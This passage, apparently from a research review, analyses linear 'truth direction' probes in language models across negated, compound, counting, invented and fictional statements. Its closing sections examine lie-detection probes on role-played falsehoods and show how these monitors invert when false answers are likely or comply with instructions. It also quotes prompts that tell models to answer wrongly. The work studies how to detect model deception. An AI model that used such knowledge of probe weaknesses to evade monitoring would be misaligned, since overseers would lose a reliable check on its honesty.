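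The relative sizes of the two terms changed accordingly. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. If the two are perpendicular, these shares imply a cosine similarity of about −0.58 between the affirmative and negated directions. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, which was shrinking.

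Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues had picked layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their spread. That criterion counts separation along any direction, including t_P, so it can easily select a layer where association still matters as much as truth.

Truth should come later than association for negated statements because the model has to combine two pieces of information to compute it. Whether "Paris is not in Japan" is true depends on both whether the names belong together and whether the sentence contains "not". When all four kinds of sentence are equally common, neither predicts truth alone, and neither does a weighted sum of the two. The model therefore needs a nonlinear step, which it can take only once both pieces of information have reached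 the same token. Association explains the results of Poulis and colleagues' early probes better than sentence polarity, the explanation they give, because a probe that detected only "not" could not have been nearly perfect on affirmative statements.

The transition does not explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann found failures in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, well past the depth at which Llama-3.1-8B sorts negated statements correctly. They used an older model and read the activation over the last word instead of the full stop, and either difference might matter. The final layers also prepare the next token, which could make truth less prominent there. The polarity term is therefore temporary in some models but may persist in others.

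### Do more capable models get further?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that probes fail on negated statements because of the model, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made almost no difference in the more capable models.

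The trend is suggestive, but "success" here only requires an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. Bao and colleagues also tested each model at only one layer, chosen by the same criterion that Bürger and colleagues used. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two terms evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version. A model could score badly because it never develops a general truth direction, or because the chosen layer comes before the transition. Testing every layer of each model would distinguish these explanations.

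The training data is a third possible cause of failure, besides the probe and the model. Probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on two topics in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Bürger and colleagues reached about 94% accuracy with balanced training data in the closely related LLaMA3-8B. Bao and colleagues omitted TTPD because they expected t_P to matter less in capable models and because its outputs resembled those of a difference-of-means probe. Omitting it is reasonable for models in which t_P is small. For other models, balancing the data takes little effort and removes the need to know the size of t_P in advance.

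*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models use what they compute about negated statements. It compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with versions that had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The test included 748 pairs of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", each with a question about whether the statement was true. In every model, linear probes two-thirds of the way through the network separated true from false statements with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Several base models still answered the questions poorly, and post-training fixed their answers.

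The near-perfect probes are less informative than the models' answers. A probe trained and tested on negated statements can succeed by labelling a statement true when its city and country are not associated, since every true statement pairs a city with the wrong country. Association is harder to use as an explanation for the answers when a model judges both affirmative and negated statements correctly. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the negated statements perfectly, so at least some models work out the truth of a negation without post-training.

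Laubrock also located the improvement by copying activations between the base and post-trained versions of the same model. From the middle layers onwards, copying activations at the tokens after the statement transferred this improvement. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. A probe that reads activations only at the full stop could therefore miss much of what post-training changes.

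Questions with "not" remain hard even for recent commercial models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the first correctly, it repeated that answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which is consistent with a strong association overriding the negation.

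Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" through Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. The effect first reached the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", around layers 8 to 11. It then reached the final token from these and other words around layers 22 to 25. The resulting change in the final token's activation was similar for all questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change at layer 22.

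This timing fits a general truth direction that becomes dominant only in the middle layers, although Yoon and colleagues studied the choice of an answer rather than the truth of a statement. The vector that negation adds to every sentence remains in the truth direction when all the true statements are affirmative and all the false ones are negated. It cancels when both the true and false statements are negated, so it cannot by itself reverse their order. For that, a later step has to combine it with what the model has retrieved about the answer. Yoon and colleagues found such steps, in which some parts of the network stop retrieving the original answer and others promote an alternative.

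### Conjunctions and disjunctions

A conjunction ("and") is true only if both of its parts are true, so "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Japan" is false even though its first part is true. A foil made of conjunctions can contain statements with a false first part, a false second part or two false parts, and the proportions affect how much of each statement a probe needs to use. If both parts of every false conjunction were false, a probe could classify the statements correctly from one part alone.

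Marks and Tegmark make each part of a conjunction ("and") true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, independently of the other part. Both parts are then true in half of the conjunctions, so the dataset is balanced. About 83% of the false conjunctions have exactly one true part. For disjunctions ("or"), they make each part true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, so that at least one part is true in half of them. About 17% of the true disjunctions have two true parts. The template begins "It is the case either that", and someone who takes "either … or" to mean "exactly one" would call these false.

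Bürger and colleagues avoid this for most topics by offering two answers about a single subject, for example that the city of Korla is in either Azerbaijan or Russia. They make the disjunction true half the time, with exactly one correct answer when it is true, and randomise the order of the answers.

This kind of sampling limits shortcuts but does not eliminate them. A probe that judged the last part of each sentence perfectly and ignored the rest would accept every true conjunction, but also the 41% of false ones that end in a true part, so it would be 79% accurate. On the single-subject disjunctions, it would reject half of the true ones and be 75% accurate.

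Another shortcut is to add up the truth values of the parts. If each true part contributes 1 and each false part −1, a conjunction scores 2 when both parts are true and 0 or −2 otherwise. A single-subject disjunction scores 0 when true and −2 when false. The sum therefore gives an AUROC of 1 on both datasets, although it doesn't represent "and" or "or". Accuracy is lower because a threshold taken from simple statements lies at 0, which is also the score of sentences with one true and one false part. If noise determines how those sentences are classified, accuracy is again 79% for conjunctions and 75% for disjunctions.

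On LLaMA3-8B, after training on simple affirmative and negated statements, TTPD was 75.1% accurate on conjunctions and disjunctions, and logistic regression was 70.2% accurate. Both accuracies are well above chance but no better than either shortcut's. Comparing half-true conjunctions with half-true disjunctions would be more revealing, because they contain the same amount of truth but differ in truth value. A direction should score the disjunctions higher if it represents the truth of the whole sentence, but not if it adds up the truth of the parts.

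Two other observations by Bürger and colleagues are more encouraging for a general truth direction. Adding negated statements to the training data improved the separation of true and false conjunctions and disjunctions, even though these have affirmative parts. If the separation had depended only on association, removing association from the direction should not have helped. Adding compound statements to the training data helped little more. But there does seem to be some extra structure, because after t_G and t_P were removed from the activations, a direction trained on simple statements failed to transfer to compounds, while one trained with conjunctions included still worked on both conjunctions and disjunctions.

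Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on both, though the training data had already covered the individual facts. On three topics (animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary), the probes did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions, which Bao and colleagues suggest may be harder for the model to interpret.

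Another possible explanation is how the datasets were built. Bao and colleagues used sentences from Bürger and colleagues. In all three topics, a true disjunction has exactly one more true part than a false one, while a true conjunction has one more true part than most false conjunctions and two more than the rest. A noisy probe that added up the parts would therefore do slightly better on conjunctions, even if the model understood "and" and "or" equally well. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not a large one.

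The choice of layer also matters for compound statements. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, true and false conjunctions separate clearly in later layers than simple statements do. This makes sense if the model first has to judge each part. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple city statements transferred well to both negations and conjunctions.

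### Counting

Poulis and colleagues found a limit to this transfer with statements that require counting. One dataset lists two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Another lists five, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". At layer 25, probes trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on five-city lists.

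A model can judge the two-city statements without really counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country, as it would for a conjunction. This shortcut stops working at three cities. Poulis and colleagues tested lists of intermediate length and found that the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same length fell from about 1 to about 0.8 when a third city was added. It was barely lower for lists of four and five.

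The five-city dataset changes the false statements as well as the difficulty. Each false statement gives the wrong number for the listed cities and country. "Exactly 3 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by the same five names, contains the same associations as the true version. A direction that tracks association, or the number of cities that belong to the country, cannot separate the true version from the false one unless the model also compares that number with the one stated. As with negation, truth depends on a combination of two things, but here the model has to count to get one of them, the actual number of cities in the country.

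The five-city probe's AUROC of 0.82 has two possible explanations. The model may count unreliably, so that its activations contain less information about truth. Or it may count correctly but store the result in a form that a linear probe on the final token cannot fully read. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's answers, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations. They also note that the statements get longer as they get harder, which could affect the activations independently of counting. But neither poor counting nor a partly unreadable result explains why the two-city probe did so much worse than the five-city probe on the same activations. Those activations contained some linear information about truth that the two-city probe mostly failed to detect.

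## Contrast with invented and fictional statements

Unlike negated and compound statements, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is neither true nor false, because both names are invented. If a truth direction separates true statements from false ones, this sentence should score roughly halfway between the two. If it separates true statements from everything else, the sentence should score about as low as a false one. If the direction partly tracks how familiar the names are, the score could be almost anything.

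### Three datasets with a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets of true, false and Neither statements, each in affirmative and negated form. City Locations has 7,252 statements that pair cities with countries. Medical Indications has 6,903 statements that pair drugs with the conditions they treat, and Word Definitions has 8,500 that pair nouns with synonyms or categories. The Neither statements join two invented names at random, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

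The Neither statements differ from the others in more than truth value. Dies and colleagues, who reuse the datasets and add fictional statements, measured the average probability that a model assigns to the key names and terms in each kind of statement. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found:

| Statements | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.104 |
| False | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.101 |
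| Fictional | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| Invented | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

True and false statements are about equally predictable, probably in part because half of each are negated. Invented names are less than a tenth as predictable as real ones in all three domains, so a probe could pick out the Neither statements by this difference alone. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a stand-in for what a model doesn't know, and suggest more natural examples, such as facts from after its training data ends.

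### How the three-class probe works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three probes instead of one, each separating one class of statement (true, false or Neither) from the rest. Each probe uses every token, not just the full stop, which is difficult because the label belongs to the whole sentence and most tokens have nothing to do with it.

They handle this with multiple-instance learning, a method for data in which labels apply to groups of items, called bags. Here a bag is the set of token activations from one sentence. A positive bag contains at least one positive token and a negative bag contains none. Training the is-true probe takes three stages:

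1. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, learns from whole bags. True sentences are the positive bags. The SVM tries to put the most informative tokens from these bags on one side and everything else on the other.
2. The fitted SVM scores every token in the positive bags. The highest-scoring tokens become positive examples, but only if they come from the part of the sentence that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples. A parameter η sets how large a share of tokens can qualify.
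3. An ordinary SVM learns from the relabelled tokens one at a time, ignoring which sentence each came from. Its vector is the is-true direction.

The is-false and is-neither probes go through the same stages. A softmax function then converts the three scores into probabilities. If *g* is the score from probe *k*, the probability of label *k* is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), with z_k = α_k g_k + β_k

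where the constants α and β put the three probes on a common scale.

The last step, conformal prediction, replaces the single best label with a set of labels that the evidence does not rule out. It uses calibration statements kept out of training. For each candidate label *y*, it calculates how badly the label fits:

misfit(y) = (1 − (p_y − the highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

If a statement has probabilities of 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for Neither, those three labels have misfits of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. A label stays in the set if more than about 10% of the calibration statements fit their own correct labels at least as badly. On average, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if the new statements come from the same distribution as the calibration statements. The probe abstains if the set is empty or contains several labels.

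### What true/false probes do with Neither statements

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared their method with three binary probes on 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were a covariance-weighted difference of means, the TTPD classifier of Bürger and colleagues, and a probe based on principal components. They trained and calibrated all three only on true and false statements. A statement counted as Neither unless conformal prediction left exactly one label.

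All three probes often confidently labelled Neither statements as true or false. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, for example, the difference-of-means probe separated true and false city statements well, but it placed most of the Neither statements in the true or false region. It also labelled words that came before any claim was complete. In one text, it labelled a statement false at the full stop and true at a later question mark.

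Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that binary probes follow proxies that only partly reflect truth. They may be right, but a direction that reflects only truth can fail the same test if the classes overlap. One such direction is (2, 0) in the earlier two-axis example. It gives true statements an average score of 2, false ones −2 and invented-entity ones 0, each with a standard deviation of 2. At the 90% level, the prediction set includes "true" for scores above −0.56 and "false" for scores below 0.56. Only 22% of the invented-entity statements fall in the overlap and count as Neither. The other 78% are confidently labelled true or false.

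This explanation works less well when true and false statements are far apart. If each class averaged three standard deviations from the midpoint, 91% of the invented-entity statements would fall in the gap between the two regions and count as Neither. In the Llama-3-8B example, the classes were well separated and most Neither statements still got a label, so the direction probably responded to something besides truth. Activations for invented names may also be more scattered.

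The three-class probes did much better, but they had the advantage of training data that included invented names. An ordinary three-class SVM that reads only the last token also clearly beat the binary probes. The multiple-instance probe outperformed this SVM in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. So reading every token helps, but much of the improvement over binary probes seems to come from training on examples of the third class.

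Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained their probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, where it again did best. This is good evidence that the probe has not just memorised facts about one topic, such as cities. But the Neither statements in all three datasets contain invented names, so an is-neither probe that detected unfamiliar words would also work across datasets.

### Are truth and falsehood opposite directions?

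In a binary probe, the "false" direction is the reverse of the "true" direction. Separate is-true and is-false probes can have directions that are not opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the cosine similarity between these two directions was well above −1, and infer that models encode truth and falsehood as related concepts instead of as opposites.

They also report the effective rank of the pair, which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors spans and can take fractional values. For two vectors, it ranges from 1, when both lie on the same line, to at most 2. The average was 1.93 for the multiple-instance probe and 1.73 for the SVM. A value of 1.93 means that the two vectors are far from sharing a line, but it does not estimate how many dimensions truth takes up in the model.

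One-against-all training would produce such a result even in a model with a single truth axis. The is-true probe contrasts true statements with false and Neither ones, while the is-false probe contrasts false statements with true and Neither ones, so both directions point away from the Neither statements. In the two-axis example, where truth is a single axis by construction, the difference of means gives (1.5, 1) for is-true and (−1.5, 1) for is-false, with a cosine similarity of −0.38.

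If the averages of the three classes are equally far apart, the angle between the two directions is 120 degrees (a cosine of −0.5). Two vectors of equal length at this angle have an effective rank of 1.93 under the usual definition, which is based on the entropy of the singular values. The directions would be exact opposites only if the Neither average lay on the line through the true and false averages.

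Training on every token probably brings the two directions even closer. The tokens of "The city of Riga is in" are negative examples for both probes, so both directions should partly encode whether a claim has just been completed. The SVM is trained only on the last token and has no such examples, which would explain why its two directions are more nearly opposite.

The result still shows that Neither statements differ from true and false ones along some additional direction. But tests that use only invented names cannot determine whether that direction reflects the lack of a truth value or the strangeness of the names.

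### Relabelling Neither statements as true

Fictional statements can help separate the two explanations because the names in them are often familiar. Dies and colleagues collected 700 about cities, 804 about medicine and 2,448 about words, such as "Snozzberry is a type of berry." The cities come from sources such as novels, films and games, and the words come from Roald Dahl's invented vocabulary and the constructed languages Dothraki and Na'vi.

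Fictional names are more familiar in some domains than in others. In the table above, fictional city names are nearly as predictable as real ones. The names of fictional drugs and diseases are much closer in predictability to invented names, so the contrast between "familiar" and "unfamiliar" Neither statements is weak in medicine.

The relabelling test by Dies and colleagues is the closest to a direct test of what happens when the statements contrasted with true ones change. They move one group of Neither statements to the true side and refit the multiple-instance probe. They have published two versions of the study, with different measures and quite different numbers.

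The November 2025 version of the paper by Dies and colleagues covered 16 models. On word definitions, relabelling the invented statements rotated the truth direction by nearly 90 degrees. Dies and colleagues also counted the test statements whose label changed from true to not true or the reverse. Relabelling invented statements changed 4.8% of labels for cities, 12.2% for medical indications and 40.6% for word definitions. The city counts add up to 487 out of 10,000, or 4.9%, although the table gives the total as 460.

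Relabelling fictional statements had a smaller effect. Dies and colleagues reported a maximum of 8.2%, but their counts for word definitions give 9.0%. They concluded that unfamiliar statements disturb a model's representation of truth more than familiar ones do.

This conclusion is hard to draw from the rotation, because relabelling changes the true class as well as the class it is contrasted with. The size of the change depends on how many statements are moved. Word Definitions has 3,500 invented statements and only 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, invented statements make up 59% of the "true" class. The share is 39% for cities and 25% for medical indications.

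In the two-axis example, the average activation of each class is the same for all three domains, and only the class sizes differ. With the real class sizes, and leaving out the fictional statements and random vectors, relabelling the invented statements rotates the difference of means by 32 degrees for medical indications, 52 degrees for cities and 79 degrees for word definitions. A near right angle on word definitions is therefore roughly what we should expect if familiarity is about as prominent as truth, and it doesn't show that the model represents truth less stably in that domain.

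Class sizes don't fully explain the flips, however, since medical indications had more flips than cities despite a smaller share of invented statements. Drug facts are presumably harder for these models, so more of them would lie near the decision boundary, where a small rotation of the truth direction is enough to change the label.

A cleaner test would keep the true class fixed and change only the statements contrasted with it. Dies and colleagues came close to this in a variant described in a footnote to the November version, where they added each type of Neither statement separately to either the true or the false class. Adding a type to the false class leaves the true class unchanged, so comparing the resulting directions would measure only the effect of changing the false class. However, they say only that the results were "qualitatively similar" and give no figures.

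### Why the 2026 numbers are smaller

The 2026 version covers 21 models and focuses on the share of true labels lost, which it calls the retraction rate. The median rate across models was below 2% for cities, below 4% for medical indications and below 8% for word definitions. Dies and colleagues say that invented statements still often caused at least as much instability as fictional ones.

The counts behind these figures, pooled over all the models, suggest otherwise. They give these retraction rates:

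| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

For cities, relabelling the fictional statements removed more true labels than relabelling the invented ones. Relabelling the meaningless random vectors removed about as many true labels as relabelling the invented statements, except for cities, where it removed more. The retraction rates therefore give little reason to think that the probe is sensitive to unfamiliar statements in particular.

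Relabelling invented statements spelled like real names did produce the opposite kind of flip, which Dies and colleagues call an expansion and discuss mostly in an appendix. Among true statements that the original probe had missed, the refitted probe labelled 63% true for cities, 52% for medical indications and 60% for word definitions, compared with 14%, 14% and 21% for random vectors.

One plausible explanation is that the original probe had partly learned to treat unfamiliar names as a sign of "not true", so it rejected true statements about obscure places, drugs and words. Counting statements with invented names as true would have removed that association. The larger "true" class may also have made the probe more likely to classify any statement as true.

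The probe seems to respond to how names are spelled as well as to whether they are familiar to the model. In the medical data, the two sets of invented statements are the same size, and the models assign them similarly low probabilities. Relabelling the set whose names are spelled like real ones recovered 52% of the misses, but relabelling the set whose names are spelled like fictional ones recovered only 23%.

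Expansions also explain much of the difference between the two versions of the study. Counting flips in both directions, as in November, gives 4.3% for cities, 8.6% for medical indications and 15.0% for word definitions in the 2026 data. By this count, the city result hardly changed, but a large gap remains for word definitions, between 15.0% and 40.6%.

The choice of models can explain only part of the drop in the flip rate. The 2026 version adds five larger models, with 27 to 73 billion parameters. Even if these had no flips, the rate for word definitions would have fallen only to about 31%.

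The rest of the difference between the two versions may come from a change in the foil. The November version had one set of invented statements, so relabelling it left none in the foil. The 2026 version has two sets and relabels only one at a time, so the probe still learns from the other that unfamiliar names can be "not true". In the two-axis example with a mixed foil, moving all the invented-entity statements to the true side lowers the cosine similarity with the starting direction to 0.38. Moving only half of them gives a direction of about (1.33, 0) and a cosine similarity of 0.83.

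Some of the lost labels may not have been errors. Dies and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to suggest themes among the retracted statements, then merged the suggestions by hand. Common themes were rare words such as "ptomaine", ambiguous names such as Lima in Ohio, and questionable category claims. One supposedly true statement was "A violin is a string", which most people would call false.

### Prompting is a different test

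The 2026 version also has a behavioural test, in which the effects are much larger. Dies and colleagues placed 100 statements from one group before a question about a true statement, and the model chose between "true", "false" and "neither true nor false". They counted a true statement as retracted if the model chose "true" without the added statements but not with them.

For cities, the median retraction rate was 51% to 53% after invented statements and 27% after fictional ones. For word definitions, it was 49% to 67% after invented statements and 34% after fictional ones. The ordering was similar with shorter contexts of 20 or 50 statements and with a baseline in which the model first read true statements instead of nothing.

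The probing and prompting experiments change different things, though Dies and colleagues present them as two versions of the same perturbation. In the probing experiment, the activations stay the same and the labels used to fit the probe change. In the prompting experiment, the model's input text changes and no probe is refitted. After 100 sentences about places that don't exist, there is some reason to doubt the next one, or to prefer the answer "neither". The high retraction rates are worrying for anyone who relies on a model's answers, but they are not evidence that its truth direction moved. Fitting a probe on plain statements and applying it to the same statements after each kind of context could test whether it did.

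*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, partly addresses this question by probing statements in context. It combines each statement P that a probe labels true with other statements x, which the probe labels true or Neither, in sentences of the form "Given x, P." The stability of P is the share of these sentences in which the probability of "true" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe labels true by themselves. The median stability across 12 models was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medical indications and 0.74 for word definitions.

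A new probe, trained on conditional sentences, classifies these sentences. Its training labels follow a rule from three-valued logic, under which "Given x, P" has the truth value of P unless x is false, in which case it is Neither. If P and x were classified correctly, every sentence used to measure stability should therefore count as true. A low score can mean that the context disturbed the representation of P or that one of the probes made a mistake.

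The study shows that stability is more than noise in a single model. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or unstable across models, even after allowing for how strongly the probe labelled each one true. When a simulated user repeatedly objected, the models' answers changed more on average for less stable statements than for equally probable but more stable ones in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. However, the confidence interval excluded zero in that direction in only 11 of the 36.

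### The difference of means is more fragile

These results depend a good deal on how one fits the direction. Dies and colleagues repeated their relabelling test with a difference-of-means probe, which they warn becomes strongly unstable when Neither statements are added to the true and false ones. In the November version, some models had nearly perpendicular directions after every kind of relabelling, including that of random vectors.

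The most disruptive group also differed between the two versions. In the November version, it was the fictional statements. Relabelling them made the difference-of-means probe lose 24% of its true labels for cities, 52% for medical indications and 19% for word definitions, compared with 1%, 8% and 6% for random vectors. In the 2026 version, the probe lost 6%, 5% and 12% with fictional statements, and 40%, 54% and 79% with random vectors. The models were largely the same, which suggests that the reversal came from the probe and the make-up of the data. Dies and colleagues also attribute the instability to the probe rather than the models.

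The September 2026 study found a milder version of the same problem. An SVM that used only the final token reproduced most of the study's results, but the difference-of-means method showed weaker contrasts between domains and a less consistent link with the models' behaviour. The study attributes this to the method not being designed to produce calibrated probabilities for three classes.

Adding Neither statements that are easy to tell from true ones can shift a difference of means but leave an SVM's direction almost unchanged. Every statement counts equally toward its class average, so a large group of unusual statements shifts the difference of means wherever the group lies. An SVM depends mainly on the statements near its boundary and is little affected by those far away on the correct side. But if familiarity helps separate the statements near the boundary, the SVM direction will reflect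 familiarity as well as truth.

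## False statements that are likely, instructed or believed by a character

"Paris is in Japan" contains familiar names and has a clear truth value, so it avoids the problems of invented and fictional statements. But it differs from "Paris is in France" in other ways besides being false. A language model assigns it a lower probability. As an answer to a question, it breaks the norm of answering correctly, which assistant models learn in post-training. And usually no character in the text believes it. A direction fitted to separate true statements from false ones like this could therefore reflect likelihood, compliance with that norm, or agreement with a speaker, as well as truth. Distinguishing these possibilities requires false statements that are likely, that comply with an instruction, or that a character believes.

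### Likely and unlikely text

Marks and Tegmark tested the likelihood explanation by fitting a direction to likelihood. They used LLaMA-13B to generate 10,000 texts and ended each with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The texts, which include a market report on knitted sweaters and a question about Python, are not factual claims. A probe trained on them learns to separate likely endings from unlikely ones.

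This probe was accurate on affirmative Spanish vocabulary, where true statements tend to be more probable than false ones. It did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where false statements tend to be more probable. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements are accurate on both kinds of dataset, so they must use something besides likelihood.

The control does not rule out that a direction fitted only to affirmative statements partly reflects likelihood. Using the 100th most likely token is also a crude way to make text improbable, because it can leave a sentence incoherent. "Paris is in Japan" is coherent but false, and a model may represent these two kinds of improbable text differently. A more demanding test would apply a truth probe to text in which the false answer is the likely one.

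### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues ran such a test as part of a larger study of role-play. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model asserts as an ordinary assistant. A model playing a flat-earther is therefore lying when it says the Earth is flat, even though the character believes it. They chose this definition because users see the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it, though one could object that an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying.

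The dataset has 15 characters, five each from the real world (such as an astrologer), fiction (such as a wizard from *Harry Potter*) and history (such as a phrenologist). A system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation, introduces each character with a line like "You are a staunch flat-earther" but doesn't specify how to answer the questions. An automated pipeline wrote yes/no questions where the character's beliefs contradict the facts, and 1,486 remained after filtering by a language-model judge and a human check. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, correctly as the assistant and falsely as the character, giving 8,916 answers.

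In this form, the system prompt alone is enough to tell whether an answer is true, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt comes before both a statement that the Moon landing was real and a statement that the government faked it.

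The shared prompt also reverses how truth correlates with likelihood and with compliance. In the original pairs, the true answer was more likely 83% of the time. After a character prompt, the model would write the false answer by itself, and that answer also complies with the prompt. A probe that relies on likelihood or compliance should then rank false answers above true ones.

### Reversing one correlation at a time

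Von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller test sets to find out which confound matters. In each set, truth conflicts with one other property.

In the likelihood set, the model plays a game that awards a point for each wrong answer to an easy question, such as whether 11 is prime. After a series of mostly wrong answers, another wrong answer is nearly certain. Its average log-probability is −0.001, compared with −4.4 for the correct answer.

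In the belief set, a character believes something false. For example, Nora believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. The answer 13 therefore matches her belief, although no instruction requires the model to give it.

In the compliance set, some prompts require an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 then appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. Other prompts require parentheses, so bracket shape alone cannot explain a probe's score.

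The sets have limitations. Each question in the likelihood game includes a note giving the correct answer, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the reply matches the note. In the compliance set, the wrong kind of bracket both breaks the instruction and is improbable. Each set also has only 200 to 400 answers, built from simple templates, which probably makes extreme scores more common. One probe scored 0.791 on the belief set in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4.

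Von Klinski and colleagues tested nine existing linear probes, counting two versions of the one trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probes differ mainly in the contrast used to fit them. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the new probe in the last row:

| Contrast used to fit the probe | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
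| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Stories with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
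| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Repeating or contradicting the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Chat-format statements plus demands for wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

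Most of the existing probes look usable with separate prompts. Under the shared prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328 and one of the two probes based on honesty instructions falls from 0.862 to 0.438, so both rank false answers above true ones more often than not. The drop is often larger in the Gemma models. The other honesty-instruction probe falls from 0.982 to 0.201 in Gemma 3, and the "Did you lie?" probe falls from 1.000 to 0.171 in Gemma 4.

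One possible explanation is that probes work badly on any answer the model would not have written in that context. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by placing both the true and the false answer after the ordinary assistant prompt. The false answer is out of place there, but the true answer is again the more likely one and the one that complies with the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.991 and the weaker honesty-instruction probe to 0.819. Seven of the nine existing probes did better than under the character prompts, so whether the true or the false answer is more likely and compliant seems to matter more than whether the text was placed artificially.

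### Why compliance reverses the ranking

Eight of the nine existing probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on compliance. The ninth, based on the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956. That score is hard to count as a success, because the probe inverted completely on the belief set and mostly inverted on the original answers. Its developers had also chosen its sign to suit their own results.

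A probe trained on cities and Spanish words may respond to brackets partly because its chat-format training data doesn't separate truth from compliance. The user's message in that version asks the model to state a fact, so every false statement also fails to do what the user asked. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain-text version contains no request and still scored 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that post-training, which teaches models to be honest, may itself link dishonesty with non-compliance in the models' activations.

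A direction can score near 0 and still have a truth component. The algebra is the same as for negation, except that a compliance component *c* replaces association alongside the truth component *t*. If truth and compliance always agree in training, the difference of means is 2*t* + 2*c*, and correct answers in the compliance set score below wrong ones whenever *c* is longer than *t*. As with negation, the remedy is to train on examples in which the two disagree.

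### Adding falsehoods that obey an instruction

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with this kind of data, using affirmative statements, negated statements and questions whose system prompt demands the wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" goes into the true class and "No" into the contrast class. The contrast class now includes false answers that follow an instruction and to which the model assigns over 99% of the probability shared between the two answers. As with negation, the true class also changes, because it now includes answers that violate the instruction.

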